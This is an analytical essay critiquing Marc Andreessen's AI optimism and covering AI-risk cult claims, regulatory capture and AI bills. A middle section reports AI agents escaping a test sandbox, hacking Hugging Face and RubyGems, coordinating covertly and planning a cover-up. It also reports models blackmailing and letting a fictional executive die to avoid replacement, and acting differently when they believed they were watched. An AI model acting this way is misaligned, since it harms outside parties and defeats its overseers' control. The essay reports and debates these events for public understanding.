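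The prospect of airstrikes is a good objection to one remedy, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Jacobs thought that remedy came from about the least typical critic Andreessen could have chosen.

People can learn from mistakes they survive and notice in time. After fires burned down cities, survivors rebuilt them with wider streets. The disagreement about AI is over whether the first serious failure would leave anyone able to correct it. Humanity's survival so far can't settle that, because any species that has not yet destroyed itself has the same record.

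Andreessen is more convincing when he says that nobody can learn to make a machine safe without building it. Researchers found blackmail and sabotage in 2025 by testing real models. But his method requires somebody to stop when a test goes badly, and in the essay he asks that companies build "as fast and aggressively as they can".

Andreessen told Thompson that he has what the economist Thomas Sowell calls a constrained vision. People with this vision proceed a step at a time, aware of how little they understand, while those with an unconstrained vision expect sweeping change and try to bring it about. Thompson pointed out that he seemed quite unconstrained about the benefits of AI, and Andreessen answered that he expected only slow progress, a kind of slouching towards utopia. The essay is hard to read as a prediction of slow progress, and humility about the future would also rule out certainty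 that AI will never threaten anyone.

### Has AI met Andreessen's own tests?

Thompson asked Andreessen whether anything could change his mind. Andreessen said it would if AI woke up one day and started doing "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do". He imagined it building its own chip plants, developing a fusion generator, or hiring a killer to murder him, with a money trail leading back to the machine. He said people should be alarmed if that happened.

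The incident that comes closest took place in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Some of them broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* adds that the agents planned a cover-up and were persistent and well coordinated, though not superhumanly intelligent.

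METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them, more than to steal the answers. This resembles the boat that circled the lagoon, on a much larger scale. Training rewards a system for scoring well, and learning how the scoring works helps it do that, whatever its developers intended. On METR's reading, the agents showed no hatred of people and no wish for power, which supports Andreessen's point that machines lack an animal's drive to conquer. But they had an aim that nobody had given them, and they broke into another company to pursue it. METR's conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because the reasons a model writes down are not always what produced its behaviour.

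Whether the agents had "decided" to do this is disputed. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition, and describes the secret messages, rule-breaking and hidden cheating as learned tactics. They probably are, but people learn their tactics too. If "decided" requires more than choosing an unrequested course of action and concealing it, Andreessen would have to say what to look for, or his test becomes unfalsifiable. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the agents passed it, although they did not simply wake up one day and start hacking, since OpenAI had set them to do it.

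The same two writers don't find their own conclusion reassuring. They argue that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, let alone self-aware, and that asking what these systems can do makes more sense than asking whether they are conscious. This is close to Butterick's point, though the two writers dislike talk of apocalypse as much as Andreessen does.

Other companies and websites had similar trouble. The Nation counts four break-ins by Anthropic's agents and one by Meta's, and reports that OpenAI's agents also hit a German wiki and RubyGems, a widely used library of shared code. The researchers who uncovered the RubyGems episode said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the agents' actions benign. Anadolu Agency reported that the first three of Anthropic's break-ins happened during tests that Anthropic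 had configured wrongly, so not every case involved an agent escaping its restrictions.

The other tests remain unmet, since no AI system is known to have built a chip plant or a power station. Andreessen joked to Thompson that a hostile baby AI in a Silicon Valley laboratory can't take over the world because Nvidia has run out of chips. He has a point, since factories take years to build and need thousands of workers. But a system that can break into other people's computers has less need for its own, and the July agents did not need a fusion generator.

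No AI has hired a killer either. The nearest thing is another of Anthropic's 2025 tests, in which the executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a dangerous room, and most of the models took a step that would have let him die. He was fictional, and the researchers had built the scenario to leave the model little choice. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, against about 7% of those where it said it was being tested, which suggests that the models weren't simply treating the exercise as a story. The trapped-executive test is evidence only of what models might do.

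Thompson had also wondered whether people could simply pull the plug once they spotted such behaviour, and Andreessen did not really take this up. OpenAI's account of the July incident suggests that it isn't so simple. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face made it public on the 16th, but OpenAI, which could have switched the agents off, did not work out until the 20th, about a week after the attack ended, that they were its own and probably responsible. It then moved to contain them, so people did regain control, and nobody is reported to have been hurt.

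Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the independent report, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to The Nation. No one can measure that, and the remaining part would include everything to do with the physical world. Her worry that future groups of agents could cover their tracks better is easier to assess. If they did, Andreessen's plan of dealing with problems as they appear would be harder to follow.

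### What Andreessen said in 2026

Andreessen was as hopeful about AI as ever in several public statements in the months before the break-in. In May he told Joe Rogan that its long-term effect would be "overwhelmingly positive", according to the firm's summary of their conversation. *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), also a conversation, went up on 29 June, less than two weeks before the attack. Its title refers to p(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. According to the summary, he warned that many of the biggest barriers to progress are regulation, policy and infrastructure, not technology.

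In April he had made a different argument, reported in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), that utopians and doomers are both "too optimistic about the pace of change" because the world consists of eight billion people and their messy affairs. This is more plausible than the category-error argument. New technology does spread slowly through hospitals, schools and governments, and anyone who expects AI to transform them within a year or two will probably be disappointed. But the argument is about speed, so the doomers could still be right later. It also applies less well to software that acts without waiting for anyone to adopt it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a gap in a test environment, and the attack was over in three days.

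## Is concern about AI risk a cult?

After arguing that AI will not decide to kill anyone, Andreessen questions the motives of people who think it might, which he says he would not normally do. He suspects that some of the inventors who sound the alarm are boasting, because confessing guilt is also a way to claim importance. He also thinks that some safety researchers raise the alarm because it is their job, and that "AI risk" has become a cult. He says the cult is obvious to everyone in the San Francisco Bay Area, though probably not to people elsewhere. He says it has drawn in some real industry experts and a number of wealthy donors, including, until recently, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX. He concludes that its beliefs should not shape the law.

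### Guilt as a way of claiming credit

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the atomic bomb, later agonised about it in public. According to Andreessen, the mathematician John von Neumann responded, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Andreessen applies the remark to people who warn about AI while building or funding it, and advises readers to watch their actions rather than their words.

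Andreessen links to a review in the London Review of Books by the historian of science Steven Shapin, which gives the remark second-hand. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled that von Neumann "used to say" it, with "profess" where Andreessen has "confess". Ulam did mention it in connection with Oppenheimer, so Andreessen's error is small, but von Neumann seems to have been repeating a favourite joke rather than responding to a particular confession.

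The rest of Shapin's review gives the theory less support. Most of the bomb's scientists saw no need to apologise, which is odd if professing guilt was an easy way to claim credit. Oppenheimer also opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the government withdrew his security clearance in 1954 partly because of this. Vanity may well have played a part in his expressions of guilt, since a friend remembered him strutting after the first test, but if he had only wanted credit for weapons, he would have had no reason to obstruct a bigger one.

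Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, fits Andreessen's advice better. Bethe called the hydrogen bomb a means of exterminating whole populations, then worked intensively on it. He reasoned that the Soviets would get one too, and that somebody else would do the work if he didn't. The heads of AI companies give much the same reasons for building AI while warning about it. But Bethe's actions don't show that he was posing, and he wrote years later that he still felt he had done the wrong thing.

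The companies' conduct since 2023 partly supports Andreessen's argument. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds at which a model would require caution, then moved them as competition grew. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading start-ups could in theory slow down at any time, but that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading for potentially record-breaking share sales. OpenAI did stop some of its training, but this is weaker evidence of sincerity than a pause before an accident would have been. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that Sam Altman said the breach had forced it to.

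Some people who warn about AI risk do pass Andreessen's test, which judges sincerity by actions. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports.

### A definition with AI written into it

Andreessen groups what he calls the AI cult with other Californian cults, such as the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family. He says many cults are harmless but some end in violence and death. He offers almost no evidence of his own, relying instead on links to a *Vanity Fair* article about California's cults, a newsletter essay by Rao, a Twitter post, and a former MIRI researcher's account of her time there.

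Andreessen then copies Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserts AI terms in square brackets. Millenarianism is the belief that the world will be totally transformed and that a faithful group will survive the change or bring it about.

| Wikipedia's definition, in paraphrase | What Andreessen inserts |
|---|---|
| A group or movement holds the belief | AI risk doomers |
| Society is about to change fundamentally | The arrival of AI |
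| Everything will be different afterwards | AI utopia, dystopia or the end of the world |
| Only dramatic events can change the world | AI bans, airstrikes on data centres and nuclear strikes, which would "prevent AI" |
| The devout will bring about the change or survive it | Nothing |
| A disaster or battle comes first | An AI apocalypse, or its prevention |
| A new, purified world follows | AI bans |
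| The believers get their reward | Or at least an admission that they were right |

The criterion of an expected transformation fits almost everybody in the debate, because "utopia, dystopia and/or end of the world" all count. It fits Andreessen himself, who calls AI possibly the most important thing our civilisation has ever created, and excludes only people who think AI won't matter much.

Far fewer people worried about AI believe that only dramatic events can save us, and Andreessen's insertion reverses this part of the definition. Millenarians long for a great change and expect dramatic events to bring it about, whereas the people he describes want to prevent the change. They disagree about how much prevention is needed, and some want extreme measures.

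Andreessen quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and adds his own comments about AI in brackets, but he adds none to the phrase saying that "a group of the devout and dedicated" will bring about or survive the coming change. That phrase fits some people well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley once saw itself as one of the few organisations that could save the world. The phrase fits Geoffrey Hinton badly, since he spent most of his career building neural networks and expects no special role for himself in the change.

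A ban on AI does not much resemble the purified world, because it would leave the world roughly as it is. The historian Norman Cohn, who wrote the standard work on medieval millenarian sects, defined them by the salvation they expected, which was collective, earthly, imminent, total and miraculous. Some people who fear AI do hope for something like that if AI goes well. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, mentions a cure for ageing. But most of the worried researchers promise only a smaller chance of disaster.

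Andreessen's own forecast fits this element much better. He says that if machines replaced all human labour, the result would be "a straight spiral up to a material utopia". He describes the engineers who build AI as heroes who face a wall of fear-mongering. This does not make him a cultist, and he does not call for bombing anything. But his method would count almost anyone who expects a great deal from AI as a cultist. Millenarian belief is also common. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of American adults said that humanity was living in the end times, and few of them belong to cults like the Manson Family.

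### What Yudkowsky proposed

The airstrikes Andreessen mentions in brackets come from a March 2023 article in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, rather than a six-month pause. Countries would shut down the big clusters of graphics processors on which companies train AI, track every one of these chips sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs.

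In his insertions, Andreessen adds nuclear strikes, which Yudkowsky did not propose. Yudkowsky explained afterwards that he meant a conventional attack, which countries should carry out even if the target threatened to reply with nuclear weapons, and that he still opposed using nuclear weapons first. He admitted that attacking a country that had signed no agreement would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, was harsher than his own wording but had some basis, because he had ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

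Andreessen attributes these ideas to a much larger group. He writes that "these actors", the believers in killer AI, want restrictions ranging from a ban to airstrikes and nuclear war, and that "their position" already calls for physical violence. But neither the open letter of March 2023 nor the May 2023 statement on extinction mentioned airstrikes, and the hundreds who signed the statement, including Hinton, had not endorsed them.

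Readers who shared much of Yudkowsky's fear argued about his article as soon as it appeared. Under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), one commenter reported breaking down in tears and wanted everything shut down. Another expected the article to destroy the field's credibility. A third, who was frightened of advanced AI, called the plan "absolutely insane" for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe below 20%, but thought it made sense for someone as certain as Yudkowsky. Others defended the plan as what treating AI like nuclear proliferation would look like. The tears are some evidence of the frenzy Andreessen describes, but people in a frenzy don't usually argue over probabilities.

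### Inside MIRI and CFAR

Andreessen's best evidence is *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), to which he links. Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops on clearer thinking for much the same circle as MIRI, the rationalist community that had grown up around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong. Taylor published her account on LessWrong after reading a similar one about Leverage Research, another Bay Area organisation that aimed to save the world.

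When Taylor joined MIRI, people were already asking whether it was a cult, because its members held the unusual belief that the world's future depended on a small group that included many of them. By 2017 its leaders expected human-level AI soon, and MIRI had become very secretive. Managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. People discouraged Taylor from publishing an estimate of when such AI would arrive because they thought open discussion would bring it sooner. Someone in the community told her that if she doubted it was near, she must think she reasoned better than Yudkowsky. That October she had a psychotic breakdown, to which psychedelic drugs contributed, and came to believe she had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She counted at least three other people close to the two organisations who had spent time in psychiatric hospitals.

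All this resembles a cult, but Taylor rejects the label as the main explanation. She argues that ordinary companies often harm their employees' minds too, that people commonly call start-ups cults "with good reason", and that San Francisco's start-up culture regularly produces cult-like groups. Andreessen has spent his career funding that culture, so her account is awkward for him to cite. She also did not regret choosing MIRI over a job at Google.

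People who replied disputed much of her account. A psychiatrist attributed most of the breakdowns to a smaller circle that had turned against MIRI and CFAR and, he said, encouraged people to take drugs and distrust psychiatrists. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this. One colleague from MIRI thought she was honestly reporting what she remembered. A person who knew CFAR well said that parts of a similar account did not match their own experience at all. Another former employee of both organisations, who had disliked working at either, was confident that Leverage had done wider damage of a different kind.

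The argument took place on the community's own website, where other members could read and vote on every charge, which cults seldom allow. But Taylor had kept quiet for about four years beforehand, largely out of fear.

The most serious evidence for Andreessen's warning about violence came after his essay. A small group, which the press calls the Zizians after its leading figure, broke away from the rationalists because it considered them corrupt. In 2019 police arrested several members who were protesting in masks outside a CFAR event. Six people died between 2022 and early 2025 in killings and shoot-outs that investigators have linked to the group. Prosecutors have charged one associate with murdering a landlord in Vallejo, California, in January 2025, shortly before the landlord was due to testify about an earlier attack on him, and another with murdering a Border Patrol agent in Vermont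 three days later.

Andreessen was right that a group on the edge of this world could turn dangerous, whatever the courts decide about these charges. But the charges concern a landlord and a border guard, and none involves an attempt to stop AI. The group had also made enemies of MIRI and CFAR, the organisations that Andreessen's link is about. A case more directly about AI came in November 2025, when OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a protest group committed to non-violence.

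How a group controls its members is better evidence of whether it is a cult than how it views the future. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied cults, looked for a leader whom members come to worship, coercive persuasion, and exploitation of members by those at the top. On Taylor's account, MIRI in 2017 had some of the first two. She describes less of the third, though she says she took a pay cut to work there. The wider field has no single leader, and its best-known figures quarrel constantly, so the comparison is weaker outside the Berkeley community around MIRI.

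### Where a belief came from

Even if MIRI had been a cult in every sense, its claims about AI could still be true. Jack Parsons, an American rocket engineer, led a lodge of Aleister Crowley's occult religion in Pasadena in the 1940s. People who knew only that would have been right to think him strange, but he had also helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. His rockets flew, and people could measure their thrust without sharing his religion.

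The origin of a belief matters when somebody asks to be trusted. If Yudkowsky's only argument were that he had studied the problem for twenty years and was terrified, it would be reasonable to ask what those years had been like and whether anybody around him could disagree. The origin matters much less when outsiders can follow the argument or repeat an experiment, such as the shutdown tests of 2025.

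### How many researchers are worried?

Andreessen describes concern about AI risk as a cult that emerged "suddenly". If so, the concern should be rare among researchers who had no contact with the cult. In 2022, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 738 of them replied, about 17% of those it contacted. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Campaigners soon claimed, based on another result, that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from a loss of control, though only 162 people had answered that question.

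Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale in late 2023 and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Depending on how they worded the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the median estimate was 5% or 10%. Yet 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, which does not sound much like the view of an apocalyptic sect.

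The surveys have weaknesses. About 85% of the people contacted in 2023 did not reply, and worried researchers may have been keener to answer, although the team found no large differences between respondents and non-respondents in the characteristics it could observe. The answers also changed with the wording of the questions. AI Impacts comes from the community that Andreessen accuses of being a cult, and it was once based at MIRI. Andreessen's doubts about inventors as forecasters apply to the respondents too.

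Another survey came from outside that group, though not from sceptics. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT, a team led from American universities asked researchers in language technology whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of 480 respondents, 36% agreed. The team estimated that it had reached only about 5% of the researchers it wanted to survey. In a smaller study published in 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual name for the argument that different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Many of the experts who thought concern was warranted had therefore not learned the doctrine. Field also found that the least worried tended to know least about safety research, which could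 mean that its arguments persuade people or that worried people seek it out.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing progress. Nolan (2026) notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names by 2 August.

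The signatories were still a small minority of staff at the labs. An early copy of the list, saved by akrolsmir on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous and nearly half from Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter never mentions extinction, which probably made it easier to sign, and Soares thought it far too soft.

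Some of its signatories fear much worse outcomes than it describes. The Week reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Hubinger, Williams and Coxon are all on the early list of signatories.

Andreessen could answer that the letter proves his point, since the cult had drawn in industry experts by 2023 and many of these companies are in the Bay Area. But if the cult now includes the chief scientists of competing companies, who disagree about how likely disaster is and what to do about it, the word no longer describes a group that outsiders can safely ignore. The letter shows that the concern is widespread among people who know the technology well, though not that they are right.

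### Prophets on both sides

Scholars had compared belief in AI with religion long before Andreessen did, and their first subjects were mostly optimists. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that writers such as Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had adopted the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. These modern writers were dissatisfied with the present world and expected a perfect one soon, in which people would replace their bodies with something better, for example by running their minds on computers. The anthropologist Beth Singler has found both hope and despair in the same communities, whose members imagine AI leading to a kind of heaven or a kind of hell.

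The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres applied the comparison to accelerationists in a 2024 paper. They argue that people who want to rush towards advanced AI and people who fear it belong to one family of movements, which hopes for utopia through technology and has roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the two sides mainly disagree about how dangerous it is to pursue advanced AI. This describes Yudkowsky and the more fervent accelerationists fairly well, but it is much less accurate for a researcher who simply thinks the systems are unreliable. Their argument from ancestry also has the same limit as Andreessen's, because a forecast about AI can have disreputable origins and still come true.

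## Does alarm about AI serve as cover for established companies?

Andreessen describes some people who fear AI as cultists, which implies that they are sincere. He accuses AI companies of encouraging the fear to get laws that keep competitors out. He takes this idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who asked why groups with such different motives so often support the same regulation.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

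In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body where he reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew a good deal. He also found that some businesses didn't oppose costly rules and were afraid he would get rid of them.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) argues that companies and unions want regulators to protect them from competition, new technology and losses, and that a well-designed rule can do this while appearing to serve only the public. Yandle's example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers liked them because they could sell illegally while legal sellers were closed. Regulators were also content because the laws were easy to administer.

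In Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), the Baptists make the moral case in public and check that the authorities enforce the law, while the bootleggers work less visibly and put some of their expected profits into politics. He thought a regulation needs both moral appeals and campaign money to last.

The two groups also care about different parts of a law. Bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, because they want less competition but no fewer drinkers. Yandle therefore looked for bootleggers in the details of a rule, such as stricter standards for new factories than for old ones, or a requirement to use equipment that some companies already have. A 1977 American law made every new coal-fired power station install costly scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated,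 and so did eastern producers of dirty coal, who no longer had to fear that power stations would switch to cleaner western coal.

The theory predicts which rules will pass, but a rule that companies profit from may still be a good one. In the early 1990s the government restricted logging on millions of acres of federal forest to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had plenty of its own forest, and as lumber prices soared its quarterly profit rose 81% in a year. That profit is a reason a timber company might have welcomed the restrictions, but it isn't evidence about whether the owl needed protection.

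### Andreessen's version

In the 2023 essay, Andreessen calls people who sincerely fear AI the Baptists. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition by start-ups and open-source AI. He says the bootleggers win, and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong.

Andreessen's version of the "Bootleggers and Baptists" argument is harsher than Bruce Yandle's original. Yandle wrote that both groups gain from the laws they support, and his Baptists got the bars closed. Andreessen portrays the Baptists as naive and treats the rules as worthless to them even when they are right about the danger.

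Andreessen also applies the label "bootlegger" to critics who draw a salary. He first attributes this view to "a cynic" and says that anyone paid to foster panic about AI is "probably" a bootlegger. A few pages later, he writes in his own voice that some of the Baptists "are actually Bootleggers" and that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers are "paid to be doomers".

The passage names no chief executive and links to none. Its links go instead to the salaried critics:

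- For universities, Andreessen links to a Stanford announcement of a report on the progress and risks of AI. Alan Jacobs, who followed the link, found many benefits in it alongside the concerns, and called Andreessen's description a lie. Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist at Microsoft, had started the long-running study that produced the report, and he and his wife paid for it.
- For think tanks, activists and the media, he links to a Brookings article in favour of regulating AI, a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, and an opinion piece in the *Washington Post*.
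- For salaries and grants, he links to the tax filings of MIRI and to a grant announcement from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom then ran at Oxford.

None of these organisations sells AI, so none would gain customers if the law shut out start-ups. They do have a weaker interest, because donors give more to a cause that frightens them, and an institute founded to warn of a danger will rarely conclude that the danger has passed. That is a reason to check their work. But by Andreessen's test, Baptist ministers would also be bootleggers, because they draw salaries too. Pay also doesn't explain well why people choose this career, since machine-learning researchers can earn far more at AI companies, and Jessica Taylor took a pay cut to work at MIRI.

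Andreessen could have chosen donors who fit Yandle's bootlegger much better than a Brookings scholar does. Sam Bankman-Fried, whom he lists as a supporter of the AI risk "cult", had put about $500 million into Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who has financed much research on AI risk, led one of Anthropic's early funding rounds. Both men paid for warnings about AI while owning part of a company that could gain from strict rules, though neither man's investment proves that he wanted a cartel.

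### Did the banks capture Dodd-Frank?

Andreessen's evidence that bootleggers win is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He says reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but the big banks took over the reform effort and are now much larger.

Andreessen is right that the reformers who wanted to break up the big banks lost, and that the banks then grew. The Senate voted 61 to 33 against a proposal to cap the size of banks. The combined assets of the four largest, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo, grew by nearly half, from about $7.6 trillion at the end of 2010 to about $11 trillion at the end of 2022.

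But the American economy grew by about 70% in dollar terms over the same years, and the assets of all insured banks grew by more than that. The four largest banks became somewhat less dominant under Dodd-Frank. Banking had become much more concentrated earlier, through decades of mergers and then the rescues of 2008, when JPMorgan Chase bought Washington Mutual and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia.

The law also doesn't show the sign Yandle looked for, because its toughest requirements fell on the largest banks. Only banks with more than $50 billion in assets had to pass the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests and write plans for their orderly bankruptcy, and in 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion for most purposes.

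The best evidence for Andreessen's argument is the drop in new banks. More than a hundred opened in a typical year before the 2008 financial crisis, but only a handful opened between 2011 and 2016. Compliance costs hurt small banks most, because they have fewer customers to spread the costs over. However, Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that at least three-quarters of the drop would have happened without any change in regulation, mostly because interest rates were so low. On that estimate, regulation kept out some new banks but was not the main reason big banks faced so few new competitors.

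### What the charge predicts

Andreessen's charge is about motives, which nobody can observe, but it has implications that people can check. Suppose that every company releasing an AI model needs a licence, and that the lawyers, tests and paperwork cost $5 million a year. A laboratory with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on this. A start-up that has raised $8 million would have to give up. The laboratory would therefore probably welcome the rule, even though it has to pay too.

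If the law exempts every developer with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing and the laboratory still pays $5 million. This slightly favours the newcomer, so a company that wants a cartel should oppose the rule or try to remove the exemption.

If Andreessen is right, we would expect the leading laboratories to ask for rules that burden small rivals and not to oppose rules that burden themselves. A company that simply dislikes regulation would oppose both.

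### From a licence to a threshold

The charge was plausible at first. In May 2023, three weeks before the essay, Sam Altman suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Altman said he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, and six days later OpenAI wrote that models below a high threshold should need no licence.

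The exemption would have protected start-ups only until they became serious rivals to OpenAI. They would then have needed the agency's permission, and the established companies would have known most about how to get it. This is close to what Andreessen described. Two senators put licensing into a proposed framework that September, but Congress never passed it. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, and told another Senate committee that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

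While OpenAI was asking for regulation in Washington, it was resisting it in Europe. In June 2023 TIME published documents showing that the company had lobbied the European Union in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, though he withdrew the remark within days. That autumn France and Germany also pressed for lighter rules on general-purpose models, partly to help Mistral, a French start-up. In December a16z led a large investment in Mistral.

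The European law and the American bills that followed used thresholds to decide who had to comply. Most of these thresholds are based on the number of calculations used to train a model, and some also include a company's spending or revenue.

| Measure | Outcome | Developers with the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | In force since August 2024, with these rules applying from August 2025 | Presumed above 10^25 training calculations |
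| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Above 10^26 calculations and $100 million in training costs |
| California SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | Above 10^26 calculations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, after amendments |

SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks and keep a way to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported it. a16z fought the bill hard. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the firm, found that a16z paid one lobbying firm $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to work against it.

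The firm had a stronger argument than the bill's thresholds suggest, because the bill could have hurt even the start-ups it exempted. Start-ups often build on open-source models from larger companies such as Meta, which might have stopped releasing them if the law made it liable for what others did with its models. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, reduced this problem by making anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a model responsible for the result, though critics were not satisfied. Governor Gavin Newsom's reason for vetoing the bill fits poorly with Andreessen's theory. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

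In 2025 SB 53 replaced the testing requirement with a milder duty to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

### Sacks against Anthropic

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, repeated Andreessen's charge and named Anthropic. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, had published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that was damaging start-ups.

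Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said Anthropic had always preferred a national standard.

Amodei's argument is stronger on start-ups, because a company trying to shut out small rivals would not choose a law that exempts them. Sacks's accusation makes more sense if the rivals are other giants. Anthropic had published a safety policy in 2023, so it had to change very little to comply with a law requiring one. A competitor that had no such policy, or did not keep to it, would have to change more. Yandle noticed the same advantage in companies that already owned the equipment a regulation required. Anthropic also markets itself to businesses as the careful laboratory, and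 the law makes it easier for them to compare how careful it is with other laboratories. Anthropic could still be sincere, because a company that believes in safety would also adopt the policy first and then ask others to do the same.

The clearest attempts to handicap competitors that offer free models have been aimed at China. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the American government to consider banning Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and many start-ups use. Anthropic has lobbied for export controls, which limit the chips Chinese laboratories can buy. National security may well justify both measures, but they would also weaken American laboratories' rivals.

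### The laws of late 2025 and 2026

New York's RAISE Act came next. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the final version while asking for a federal law. By then, according to the Revolving Door Project, lobbying by a16z, OpenAI and others had narrowed the act significantly. The changes eased the rules for OpenAI itself, since small developers were already exempt.

Illinois took up a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. Build American AI, a group tied to the a16z-backed political committee Leading the Future, posted in support of it, while the American Innovators Network, which a16z belongs to, criticised it. Ian Krietzberg of the news site Puck suspected the firm was hedging its bets. Another possibility is that large and small AI companies now want different things, and a16z owns shares in both.

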